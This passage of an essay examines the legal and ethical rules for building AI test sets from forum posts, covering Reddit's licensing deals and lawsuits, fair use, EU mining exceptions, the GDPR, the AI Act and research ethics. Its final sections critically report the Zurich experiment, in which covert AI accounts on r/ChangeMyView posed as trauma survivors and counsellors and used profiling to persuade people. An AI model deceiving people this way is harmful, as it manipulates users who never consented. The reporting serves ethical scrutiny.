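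Sources differ in how they describe the uses permitted by Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* describes both deals as licences for training. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary of a ruling, describes them as covering the display of Reddit content in Google search and its use in both companies' AI tools. Google's announcement was broader and included plans to "display, train on, and otherwise use" the content. OpenAI's announcement emphasised bringing recent Reddit discussions into ChatGPT. None of these descriptions mentions evaluation, though "otherwise use" could include it.

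The contracts remain secret, even where a lawsuit depends on them. Google is suing SerpApi for bypassing the barriers around Google's search results, and relies partly on its agreement with Reddit to show that copyright owners permitted those barriers. A judge dismissed the first version of the suit in July 2026, and Google filed an amended one. SerpApi (2026) calls the Reddit agreement "undisclosed and unquoted" in its motion to dismiss the amended suit. Google has neither filed the agreement with the court nor quoted its operative terms, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*.

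A licence to train a model on forum posts probably also allows internal testing, because training responsibly requires measuring the result. It may not allow a laboratory to publish the test items, because Reddit charges for these posts and putting thousands of them online would give away what it sells.

OpenAI's deal with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also dates from 2024. The companies announced that OpenAI would use Stack Overflow's content to improve its models and would credit the site when ChatGPT drew on it. They did not disclose a price or mention evaluation, but improving a model arguably includes testing it.

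More importantly, Stack Overflow's users, unlike Reddit's, publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt their answers, even commercially, as long as they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. A tester can therefore rely on this licence and doesn't need a deal like OpenAI's. How she gets the answers may still matter, because in 2024 Stack Overflow began asking people who downloaded its bulk data to confirm that their projects did not include training a large language model. On its face, that condition doesn't restrict testing.

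Authors had little say in this deal either. Some Stack Overflow users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest, but moderators restored the answers and suspended several accounts.

### The unexplained r/ChangeMyView posts

OpenAI had a licensing deal with Reddit when it published its persuasion results, but it told TechCrunch in January 2025 that the r/ChangeMyView test was unrelated to the deal. It did not explain how it had obtained the posts. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* describes this step only as "Collect existing posts from r/ChangeMyView" and mentions no date, method or permission.

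There are at least three possible explanations. OpenAI may have used a copy that someone else had made. Academics have shared collections of r/ChangeMyView arguments since at least 2016. It may have collected the posts itself before it signed the deal in May 2024. Or it may have taken them from the licensed feed and meant only that the deal had not been made with this test in mind. Retraction Watch quoted a forum moderator who described the data as "a downloaded copy", which fits all three explanations.

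If OpenAI used the licensed feed, the contract would need to allow testing. If it used an older copy, that copy's terms would apply, and terms written for academic research might not allow a company to use the posts for a release decision. If OpenAI scraped the posts itself, it may have broken the same rule that Reddit accuses Anthropic of breaking. Reddit does not appear to have complained, but OpenAI is a paying customer, which gives Reddit a reason not to.

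Laboratories disclose little about how they obtain training data, and this case suggests that they disclose even less about test data. OpenAI said it trained its o3 and o4-mini models on public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* still described the exact methods of acquisition as "unclearly stated". No comparable list of sources accompanied the persuasion test.

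### Reddit's suit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in a California state court in June 2025. Reddit alleges that Anthropic had trained on Reddit posts since at least December 2021, and that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company claimed to have stopped crawling it. Reddit's claims are breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass on its servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition.

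Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copyright. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court because she found that each claim involved something beyond copying, such as contractual limits on access or the strain on Reddit's servers. This matters because fair use, which AI companies have relied on in several copyright cases, is not a defence to breach of contract.

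As Rijo points out, Thompson's order decided only which court should hear the case, and it relied on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Her statement that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by the User Agreement therefore did not settle the main issue in Reddit's favor. As of late September 2026, the merits remained undecided.

Testing comes up only in passing. Reddit cites a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers who had turned Reddit comments into "1.1M and 11k test pairs", probably meaning 1.1 million pairs for training and 11,000 for testing. Reddit presents both sets as evidence of training. If Reddit's contract theory is right, scraping comments for the 11,000 test pairs alone would have been a breach.

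Some of Reddit's other claims would be much weaker against someone who only ran tests. Reddit complains of higher server costs and slower service for its users, but a researcher who fetches 2,000 threads over a weekend would barely add to those costs or slow the site. Reddit would also lose little in licensing fees, unless it started selling licences for tests.

### Reddit's suit against Perplexity and the scrapers

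In October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping companies (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy) in federal court in New York. The defendants allegedly took Reddit's text from Google's search results instead of from Reddit. Reddit (2025) alleged that the three scrapers had accessed almost three billion pages of results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

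Reddit's main claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The measure in this case is SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated programs out of its search results through puzzles and hidden checks. On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed the claims over circumvention, trafficking in circumvention tools and conspiracy to proceed. He dismissed a second trafficking claim, along with the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, which he considered copyright claims in substance.

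Thompson had allowed claims with those same two names to proceed a few months earlier. The rulings can be reconciled because Reddit's case against Anthropic concerns visits to Reddit's own site and the contract that governs them, whereas the New York defendants allegedly scraped Google. Reddit's contract claims are therefore probably strongest against people, including testers, who collect posts directly from Reddit.

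The circumvention claims don't depend on what anyone does with the posts afterwards. According to Loeb & Loeb, Engelmayer dismissed the second trafficking claim because SearchGuard controls access to content, not its later use. A university that paid a scraping service to get past SearchGuard for a safety test could therefore face the same claim as a company that did so for a commercial product.

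People who only receive a copy are in a better position, though how much better is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports Perplexity's argument that buying scraped data cannot make it liable. Engelmayer did not dismiss Perplexity from the case on that ground, because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries itself, which somebody who downloads *ELEPHANT* does not do. But Reddit told Perplexity that commercial use requires an agreement however a company gets the content, so a laboratory should not expect Reddit to accept a second-hand copy as an excuse.

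The New York case is still at an early stage. On August 28, 2026, SerpApi filed counterclaims accusing Reddit of breaking antitrust law by shutting out every search engine's crawler except Google's. Perplexity has given up on hiring the law firm Proskauer Rose after Reddit raised concerns about the firm's past work for Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

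### Four parties and one post

Suppose four parties want the piano thread for a sycophancy test: a laboratory with a Reddit licence, a laboratory without one, a university researcher and a non-profit evaluator. The evaluator's position is the least clear, because laboratories may pay for its tests or use the results to improve their products. It also can't count on Reddit's goodwill towards non-profits. Reddit promised in June 2024 that the Internet Archive could go on crawling the site, then cut it off in August 2025, according to SerpApi's counterclaims.

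The table gives the most likely position under Reddit's rules alone, leaving aside copyright and privacy law.

| | Collect the thread from Reddit | Use it in a private test | Train a model on it | Publish it in a test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed laboratory | Yes, through the licensed feed | Probably, but the contract is secret | Yes, if the contract covers training, as reported | Probably not without further permission |
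| Unlicensed laboratory | No, unless Reddit approves | Probably not, even from a second-hand copy, because the use is commercial | No, unless Reddit approves | No, unless Reddit approves |
| University researcher | Yes, with approval | Yes, if the approval covers the test and sending posts to model companies | Only if the approval covers training | Only if the approval covers republication |
| Non-profit evaluator | Yes, with approval | Yes, if the approval covers it; doubtful if a laboratory pays for the test | Only if the approval covers training | Only if the approval covers republication |

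## Copyright and data protection law for test data

A licence from Reddit can cover the copyright in a post, because users allow Reddit to license their posts to others. Testers without a licence have to ask the authors or rely on an exception in copyright law. Licensed testers may still have duties under data protection law to the people a post describes, such as the author's sister, even if those people have never used Reddit.

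Copyright and data protection law have no separate rules for testing AI systems. They treat testing differently from training only where a general rule depends on something that differs between the two, such as the purpose of a copy or how hard it is to delete. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, explicitly mentions testing data.

### Fair use in the United States

US copyright protects a post as soon as its author writes it down. A comment consisting only of "YTA" is too short for protection, but a longer one may qualify. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled on headnotes from the legal database Westlaw, which are summaries of points of law that editors try to keep to 800 characters. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) found that the headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright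 requires. A three-sentence forum comment would probably qualify too.

Fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. ROSS and two Californian rulings from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, applied these factors to AI training. None of the three decided whether copying for evaluation is fair use, so any conclusion about test sets drawn from them is an inference.

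When courts consider the purpose of a use, they ask whether it is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a different end from the original. ROSS was a start-up whose contractors turned Westlaw headnotes into questions for training a legal search engine. It argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. The court accepted that training was an "intermediate step" which arguably made a slight difference, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But it judged the use by the final product, which would help lawyers find relevant law, as Westlaw does, and called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

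A tester has a better fair use argument than ROSS did, because she uses the forum thread to measure a model, while the people who posted in it were trying to settle who was wrong about the piano. An older case helps her more than the AI rulings do. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), another appeals court ruled that it was fair use for the company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, to store whole student essays and compare later submissions with them.

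However, the model in a sycophancy test responds to posts as the forum's readers do, and a company may use the score to improve a chatbot that people consult instead of the forum. A court that followed ROSS could consider the chatbot as well as the test. The connection is weaker than in ROSS, though, because the headnotes directly shaped ROSS's search engine, while a test post affects the chatbot only through decisions its developer makes after seeing the score.

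ROSS also had the option of writing its questions from about ten million public-domain court opinions, but the headnotes were quicker to use. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's reply: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." A tester should therefore be able to explain why she copied 2,000 quarrels instead of inventing them. She has a good answer if she needs real stories with real verdicts, but not if she only wanted to save time. Wang's finding that half of *ELEPHANT*'s retellings lost important details supports the need for real stories.

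The second factor matters less. The headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured ROSS. Forum posts are also published and mostly factual, but posters have more freedom in how they tell the story.

Copying only 2,000 posts, a tiny part of Reddit, doesn't help a tester on the third factor. ROSS pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, and the court replied that each headnote was a complete work. A tester therefore has to justify copying the whole of each post. This is easy to do for running the test, since cutting a detail may change who was in the wrong. Publishing the full posts is harder to justify, because the tester could release only the post IDs, the verdicts and her code.

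A test set would draw few readers away from r/AmITheAsshole, and a single post rarely has a market of its own. Judges disagree about whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Both Californian judges refused to count fees that authors might have earned by licensing books for training, because doing so would assume that the authors were entitled to them. The trial judge in ROSS had already counted the potential market for AI training data. If courts followed him, a market for licensed test data would weaken the case for unlicensed testing.

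In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that training will often be unlawful because models can flood the market with competing works. A test produces nothing for sale, so this concern barely applies to testing.

*Bartz* is less favorable to testers. Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies was a separate use and not fair. A court might likewise examine how a tester got her stored copies separately from how she used them. In *ROSS*, the appeals court noted that the company had tried to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials, and said this counted against it to whatever extent good faith still matters.

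Together, the factors probably favour a private test set that stores whole posts, particularly at a university. They are much less favourable to publishing the same posts in full, because a published test set gives readers complete copies, which a trained model normally doesn't, and some readers may want the text for training. A forum user is unlikely to sue over either use. US authors generally have to register a work before they can sue, and those who register late usually can't claim the fixed statutory damages that would make a case over one post worth bringing.

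The ROSS ruling binds only the federal courts of the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused a rehearing on December 2, 2026, and that ROSS plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

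### The EU's two mining exceptions

EU law has no general fair-use defence, but Directive 2019/790 contains two exceptions for text and data mining. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
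| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Condition | Lawful access to the work | Lawful access to the work |
| Can the rightsholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No, such terms are unenforceable | Yes |
| How long may copies last? | As long as research needs them, including to verify results | As long as the mining needs them |

Both exceptions let a tester copy posts, but neither lets the tester publish them online. The rule on keeping copies matters more for testing than for training, because a test set is useful only as long as its text is kept. Article 3 suits testing well because it expressly allows researchers to keep copies for verification. Each time a company relying on Article 4 reran the test, it would have to argue that the mining was still going on.

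It is debatable whether running a test counts as mining. The model analyses the post automatically, but the tester wants information about the model, and the definition seems to refer to information about the texts. Building the test set fits the definition better. For example, when Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o search r/AmITheAsshole posts for stories with a clear wrongdoer, they were extracting information from the posts themselves.

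The leading German case supports this reading. LAION, a non-profit association, published a free table of links to images with descriptions, which others used to train image generators. To build the table, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from an agency's website and checked whether it matched its description. Kneschke sued over that copy. On December 10, 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed his appeal and held that both exceptions covered the download, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). If comparing one picture with its description is mining, sorting forum posts by their verdicts probably is too.

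The agency's site had carried a reservation against such uses. The appeal court attributed it to Kneschke because he had used the agency to market his pictures. But German law requires a reservation to be machine-readable, and the court found that this one was not when LAION made the download. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the lower court had leaned towards accepting the reservation and relied only on the research exception. Because the appeal court looked at the time of the download, a photographer could still argue that software can now read an ordinary sentence, so a plainly worded refusal binds someone who copies the picture today.

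If an agency's reservation counts as the photographer's, as it did for Kneschke, Reddit's might count as the post author's, although Reddit users, unlike photographers who use an agency, don't post to market their work. Article 4 lets rightsholders reserve the right to mine their work in general, but a site whose signal covers only AI training has arguably not reserved the right to use its posts for testing.

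None of this affects a university that relies on Article 3. heise online's *AI Training* reports that the court confirmed rightsholders cannot opt out of scientific mining. The court also counted creating a dataset as part of research, because the work was methodical, verifiable and meant to produce knowledge later. Creating a test set fits that description at least as well as creating LAION's table did.

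LAION kept its research status even though companies could use the table, because no company had a decisive influence over the association. The directive excludes organisations in which a company with decisive influence gets preferential access to the results. If a laboratory controls an institute and receives its private test set before anyone else, the institute will struggle to rely on Article 3. The risk is smaller if the laboratory only pays for a study that the institute runs independently.

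The Hamburg ruling is not final. In July 2026, the case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* listed the dispute as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

A Munich ruling against OpenAI makes the legal advantage of testing over training clearer. OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and the company argued that the text and data mining exception covered this. The court disagreed because memorisation no longer served mining and left a reproduction in the model, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. An ordinary test leaves no such copy in the model, although the tester still has a copy of the posts.

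### Data protection before the first test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to information about identifiable people. It covers a post written under a username if the username or the story in the post could lead someone to the author. It also covers information that is public, which many US state privacy laws exempt.

A tester first needs a legal basis for using personal data. She could ask every author for consent, but she usually can't ask everyone they mention. A public university can often rely on its public task of research. A company would normally rely on "legitimate interests", which requires that it has a real interest, that the processing is necessary to pursue it, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. In May 2025, a court in Cologne accepted this basis in interim proceedings when it refused to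 stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts.

A tester can show necessity more easily than Meta can, because she needs thousands of posts rather than billions. It is harder to predict how her interests would be balanced against those of the people who wrote the posts. A safety test has a public benefit, but a man who asked strangers about a piano would hardly expect a company to keep his post for years as a test item.

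The GDPR generally forbids the use of special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sex life, unless a further condition is met. One such condition covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. It might cover an author's description of his own depression on an open forum, but it can't cover his description of his sister's. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

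This rule is harder to follow for training data than for test data, because nobody can read everything in a training collection. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with text. They found credit card and passport numbers and estimated that the collection's face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces. The builder of a 2,000-post test can read every post and remove those she has no right to keep, so she can't plausibly say that she overlooked the sensitive ones.

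Someone who obtains personal data from a source other than the people it describes must also tell those people, normally within a month. The GDPR waives this where notice would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, especially in research, but the researcher must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a general notice. A company that trains on billions of texts can easily argue that this exception applies. That will be harder for a tester with 2,000 usernames from a site that has private messages, at least for accounts that still exist. The sister's case is different because the tester doesn't know who she is, and the GDPR doesn't require anyone to identify a person merely to comply with it.

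### Objection and erasure

People can object to processing that rests on legitimate interests or a public task. A company must then stop, and erase the data if asked, unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A researcher may refuse an objection if the work is necessary for a public-interest task, and may refuse to erase data if doing so would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

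For a test set, that last argument is weak. Suppose a model behaves badly on k of N posts, which gives a rate of k/N. If the tester deletes one of the posts on which it behaved badly, the rate falls by

k/N − (k − 1)/(N − 1) = (N − k) / (N(N − 1))

Deleting one post from a test set of N posts changes a measured rate by at most 1/N, or 0.05 percentage points in a set of 2,000. If the rate is 50%, the change is about 0.025 points. One deletion will almost never impair the research, but hundreds might, particularly if people with one kind of story are more likely to object.

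To delete an item, the tester finds it by its number, then deletes the post, the retold version, the models' answers and any grading records that quote it. She must also tell anyone she sent the post to about the deletion, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. If she published the set, she can't recall copies others have downloaded, but she can correct her own version and announce the change.

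The developer of a trained model can easily delete the post from its stored training data. But the post also changed the model's parameters, which affected all the later training, and no part of the finished model is labelled as coming from the post. The only sure way to remove that influence is to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the post and repeat the later training without it. "Unlearning" methods try to approximate this result with less computation, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked.

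The developer may not have to do any of this. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that whether a model contains personal data has to be decided case by case. If nobody could realistically extract anything about the man from the model, its developer can argue that there is nothing to erase, but that argument would not work for a file that contains his post word for word.

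Some dataset builders have avoided removal requests by referring people to the websites that host the data. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION published only links. A tester who stores the text of forum posts can't give that answer.

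The GDPR's research provisions help mostly with the earlier steps. They treat research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, and they allow longer storage. In return, researchers must use safeguards, such as keeping only the data they need and replacing names with codes where the work permits. Countries may add exceptions, within limits. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows some research on sensitive data without consent, but generally lets researchers publish personal data only if the person agrees. Private companies can do research in the GDPR's sense, but an unpublished test used to decide when to release a product does not clearly qualify.

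### Training summaries and testing data in the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The duty does not extend to test content, so a company that only tested its model on r/ChangeMyView would not have to take account of it in the summary.

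The same article covers test data only in documents that are not made public. Companies must prepare technical documentation that covers the data they used for "training, testing and validation", including its type and provenance, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give a shorter version to businesses that build on their models. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from both duties, but not from the public summary. If OpenAI ran its persuasion test on a model it now offers in the EU, regulators could therefore ask where the posts came from, which it has not said publicly.

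Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets standards for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers' data management must cover how they collected the data, where it came from, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and how they labelled and cleaned the data. They must also look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These standards apply to testing data even if the system involves no training.

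Few safety tests built from forum posts will fall under Article 10. The Act defines testing data as data for independently evaluating a system to confirm its expected performance before release. *ELEPHANT* measured models that companies had already released, and a general chatbot is not usually high-risk. But the Act treats some tools for alternative dispute resolution as high-risk. If a company built a system to help mediators decide family disputes and used the piano thread to confirm its performance, it would have to account for where the thread came from. It might also have trouble showing that the users of an American website represent the families who will come to mediation.

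The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as dispute resolution, so developers should check the amended text before relying on either date.

### The same 2,000 posts in Europe and the United States

Suppose a public university in Germany and a laboratory in California build identical sycophancy tests from the same 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts, including the piano thread. Both have already dealt with Reddit's terms, but neither has a copyright licence.

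The university copies the posts under Article 3, so opt-outs don't bind it. Under data protection law, its legal basis for processing them is its research task. A researcher reads every post and drops 140 that discuss somebody's health or sex life. The university messages the authors it can reach and puts a notice on its website for the rest. Before it sends any posts to an American chatbot, it signs a contract with the provider that forbids training on them and provides a lawful basis for the transfer out of the EU. It publishes the post IDs, the verdicts and its code. German law also lets it show the full text to an outsider, such as an auditor, who is checking the quality of the research.

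The laboratory makes its copies in California and relies on fair use, which probably covers them as long as the set stays private. If it made the copies in Germany, it would need Article 4 and would have to respect valid opt-outs. Whether the GDPR applies is less certain. It does if the testing is part of the work of a European office or amounts to monitoring how people in the EU behave. A single collection of old posts probably doesn't count as monitoring. If the GDPR applies, the laboratory has to follow the same steps as the university, with legitimate interests as its likely basis and a weaker claim to the research provisions. As a provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, it also describes the posts in its technical documentation, but it can leave them out of its public summary.

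The university can't solve the laboratory's problems by sending it a copy, because Article 3 covers the university's research, not a company's product testing, and passing on 1,860 people's stories would need its own justification under the GDPR.

A month later, the laboratory dislikes its score and fine-tunes the model on 1,500 of the posts. It should now list those posts in its training summary, and its fair-use argument has to cover a product trained directly on them. Then the man with the piano, who lives in Hamburg, asks both institutions to erase his story. The university deletes one item and recalculates its score. The laboratory can delete the item just as quickly, but it also has to find out whether its model can still repeat what his sister said on the phone.

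## Deciding what is owed to the people who wrote the posts

A tester can comply with Reddit's rules, copyright law and the GDPR and still treat people badly. The ethical question is whether the man with the piano, his sister or the commenter who judged him could reasonably complain about how the tester used their words, even if none of them could sue.

### Why ethics boards often exempt public posts

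US universities that take federal money must have an ethics board review research on human subjects. Federal rules define this as research in which an investigator intervenes or interacts with a living person, or obtains identifiable private information. Someone who downloads old threads doesn't interact with anyone, and boards commonly reason that a post anyone can read is not private. Many boards therefore treat such projects as outside their authority.

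Recent studies of Reddit follow this reasoning. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) analysed posts from education forums without seeking consent, and its ethics review treated the posts as "public, low-risk, observational data". *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) didn't seek consent either, and noted that the posts were public and the usernames pseudonymous.

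A project can be exempt from full board review without anyone having asked whether the authors would mind. The federal definition also concerns how a researcher obtains data, whereas a test set exposes people mostly afterwards, when the tester labels and publishes their posts. Companies that do no federally funded research generally don't need to consult a board.

### The argument that the posts are already public

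The best-known reply to this argument is Zimmer (2010), *But the data is already public*, which examines a release of Facebook data. In 2008, a research team published profile data on 1,640 first-year students at an unnamed American college. The team had removed the names, required users of the data to promise not to identify anyone, and obtained approval from Harvard's ethics board. Within days, Zimmer worked out that the college was Harvard, without opening the dataset. The public codebook listed degree subjects that only Harvard offered. It also showed that five US states were each represented by only one student, so a reader who knew the college might have been able to identify those students and look up their political views. The team took the data offline.

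Jason Kaufman, who led the project, said the dataset contained almost nothing that wasn't already on Facebook. He compared his team to someone who sits in a public square and takes notes on passers-by. Zimmer replied that an observer in a square sees only whoever happens to walk past and has to guess most facts about them. Kaufman's team, he said, had recorded the politics, friendships and home states of an entire class, year after year. Some students had also probably limited their profiles to people at Harvard, and the research assistants could see those profiles only because they were at Harvard too.

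Zimmer also objected to Kaufman's idea of what privacy protects. Kaufman had asked what hackers could do with the data, as if nothing was wrong until somebody suffered harm. Zimmer prefers a view based on dignity, in which it is already an affront to take personal information out of the setting its owner chose and collect it in a database for others to examine.

Not all of this applies to Reddit. Anyone could open the piano thread, so copying it doesn't bypass a privacy setting. The man was also asking strangers to judge him, which makes r/AmITheAsshole more like a public square than a Facebook profile is. But a tester who collects 2,000 such threads, sorts them by verdict and keeps them for years is doing much more than someone who takes notes on what they overhear in a square.

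The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity helps to explain the difference. Under the theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms cover five things: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. The man told forum readers about a family quarrel in return for their judgement. In a test, a researcher sends the same story about the same people to a model company and a grading program, and the man gets nothing back. The sender, the recipients and the terms have all changed. This doesn't necessarily make the test wrong, since a new flow may serve people well, but "the post is public" is an incomplete defence because it covers only who may read the post.

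### What users say they expect

In July 2016, researchers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to survey Twitter users about academic research on tweets. Of the 368 usable responses, they focused on the 268 from people with public accounts, nearly all of them in the United States. About 61% had not known that researchers used tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to use them without permission. But if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% would agree, only 14% would refuse outright, and the rest said it would depend.

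Most of these people apparently wanted to be asked more than they wanted to say no, so a tester can't skip asking just because most of them would agree.

The survey is a rough guide to how people feel about AI tests that use forum posts. People who answer surveys for money may be friendlier to research than others, and the questions were about academics rather than AI companies, six years before ChatGPT. A post about a divorce also reveals more than most tweets, although many people on r/AmITheAsshole write from throwaway accounts. Americans who answered a later survey on social media research gave the most weight to whether people knew about the research.

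No comparable survey seems to have asked Reddit users about AI tests. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media posts about harms from AI, quotes several complaints about training. One person had only just heard of a platform's deal with an AI company and realised that two years of comments had gone into models. These examples don't show how common the complaint is, but they suggest that people object partly to finding out late. Tests that are never disclosed to the people who wrote the posts may provoke the same reaction.

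### The University of Zurich experiment

The reaction was much stronger on r/ChangeMyView in April 2025, when its members learned that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had been running AI accounts there since November 2024. The researchers wanted to test how well models could change the minds of people who didn't know they were talking to one.

Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. A program assigned each new post at random to one of three conditions:

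- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised:** another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
- **Community-aligned:** the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, the forum's mark of a changed mind.

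The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model acting as judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers said one of them had reviewed every comment for harmful content.

Personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The first three rates may be inflated. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded more than half of them, leaving 478, because the posts were later deleted. If people who delete their posts seldom award deltas, excluding those posts raises the rate, and the researchers did not say whether they had treated the human baseline the same way. The difference between personalised and generic replies was also well within the margin of error, so the most intrusive step, profiling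 people from their posting histories, had no clear benefit even on the researchers' own measure.

Counts of the AI comments vary. The Decoder gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, while the archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release has 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts, but that 21 were soon shadow-banned, which hid their comments from other users. That fits Reddit's statement, in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure.

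404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that described being raped at 15 and another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a model to label the archived comments and found that 43% claimed some identity or experience for their writer. All of those claims were false, but they include ordinary ones, such as working in tech, so the figure doesn't measure how often the accounts invented a trauma.

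The researchers also misled the models. They wrote in their profiling prompt, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the Reddit users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", but none of the users had done either.

#### Ethics advice and the response

According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university described the committee's role differently. The committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers informed nobody until the experiment was over, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

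Responsibility for the study was also disputed. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September, before the study began, and that no Zurich researchers or students worked on it while it ran. The moderators told Retraction Watch that a university commission had nevertheless formally warned the lead researcher.

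The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. They also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university initially refused, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologised. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before future experiments.

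The researchers had argued that people who know about a persuasion study don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator. That is a serious reason to go without consent, but not a sufficient one. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may do so only if the study is low-risk, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. They must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, and thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study wasn't low-risk.

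A later experiment casts doubt on the claim that there was no other method. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The participants presumably knew they were in a study, but not what the chatbot was doing. Eight weeks of this shifted views by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla did not answer exactly the same question as the Zurich study, because a private chatbot is not a public forum, but he did study covert persuasion without deceiving a forum.

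#### How testing on old posts differs

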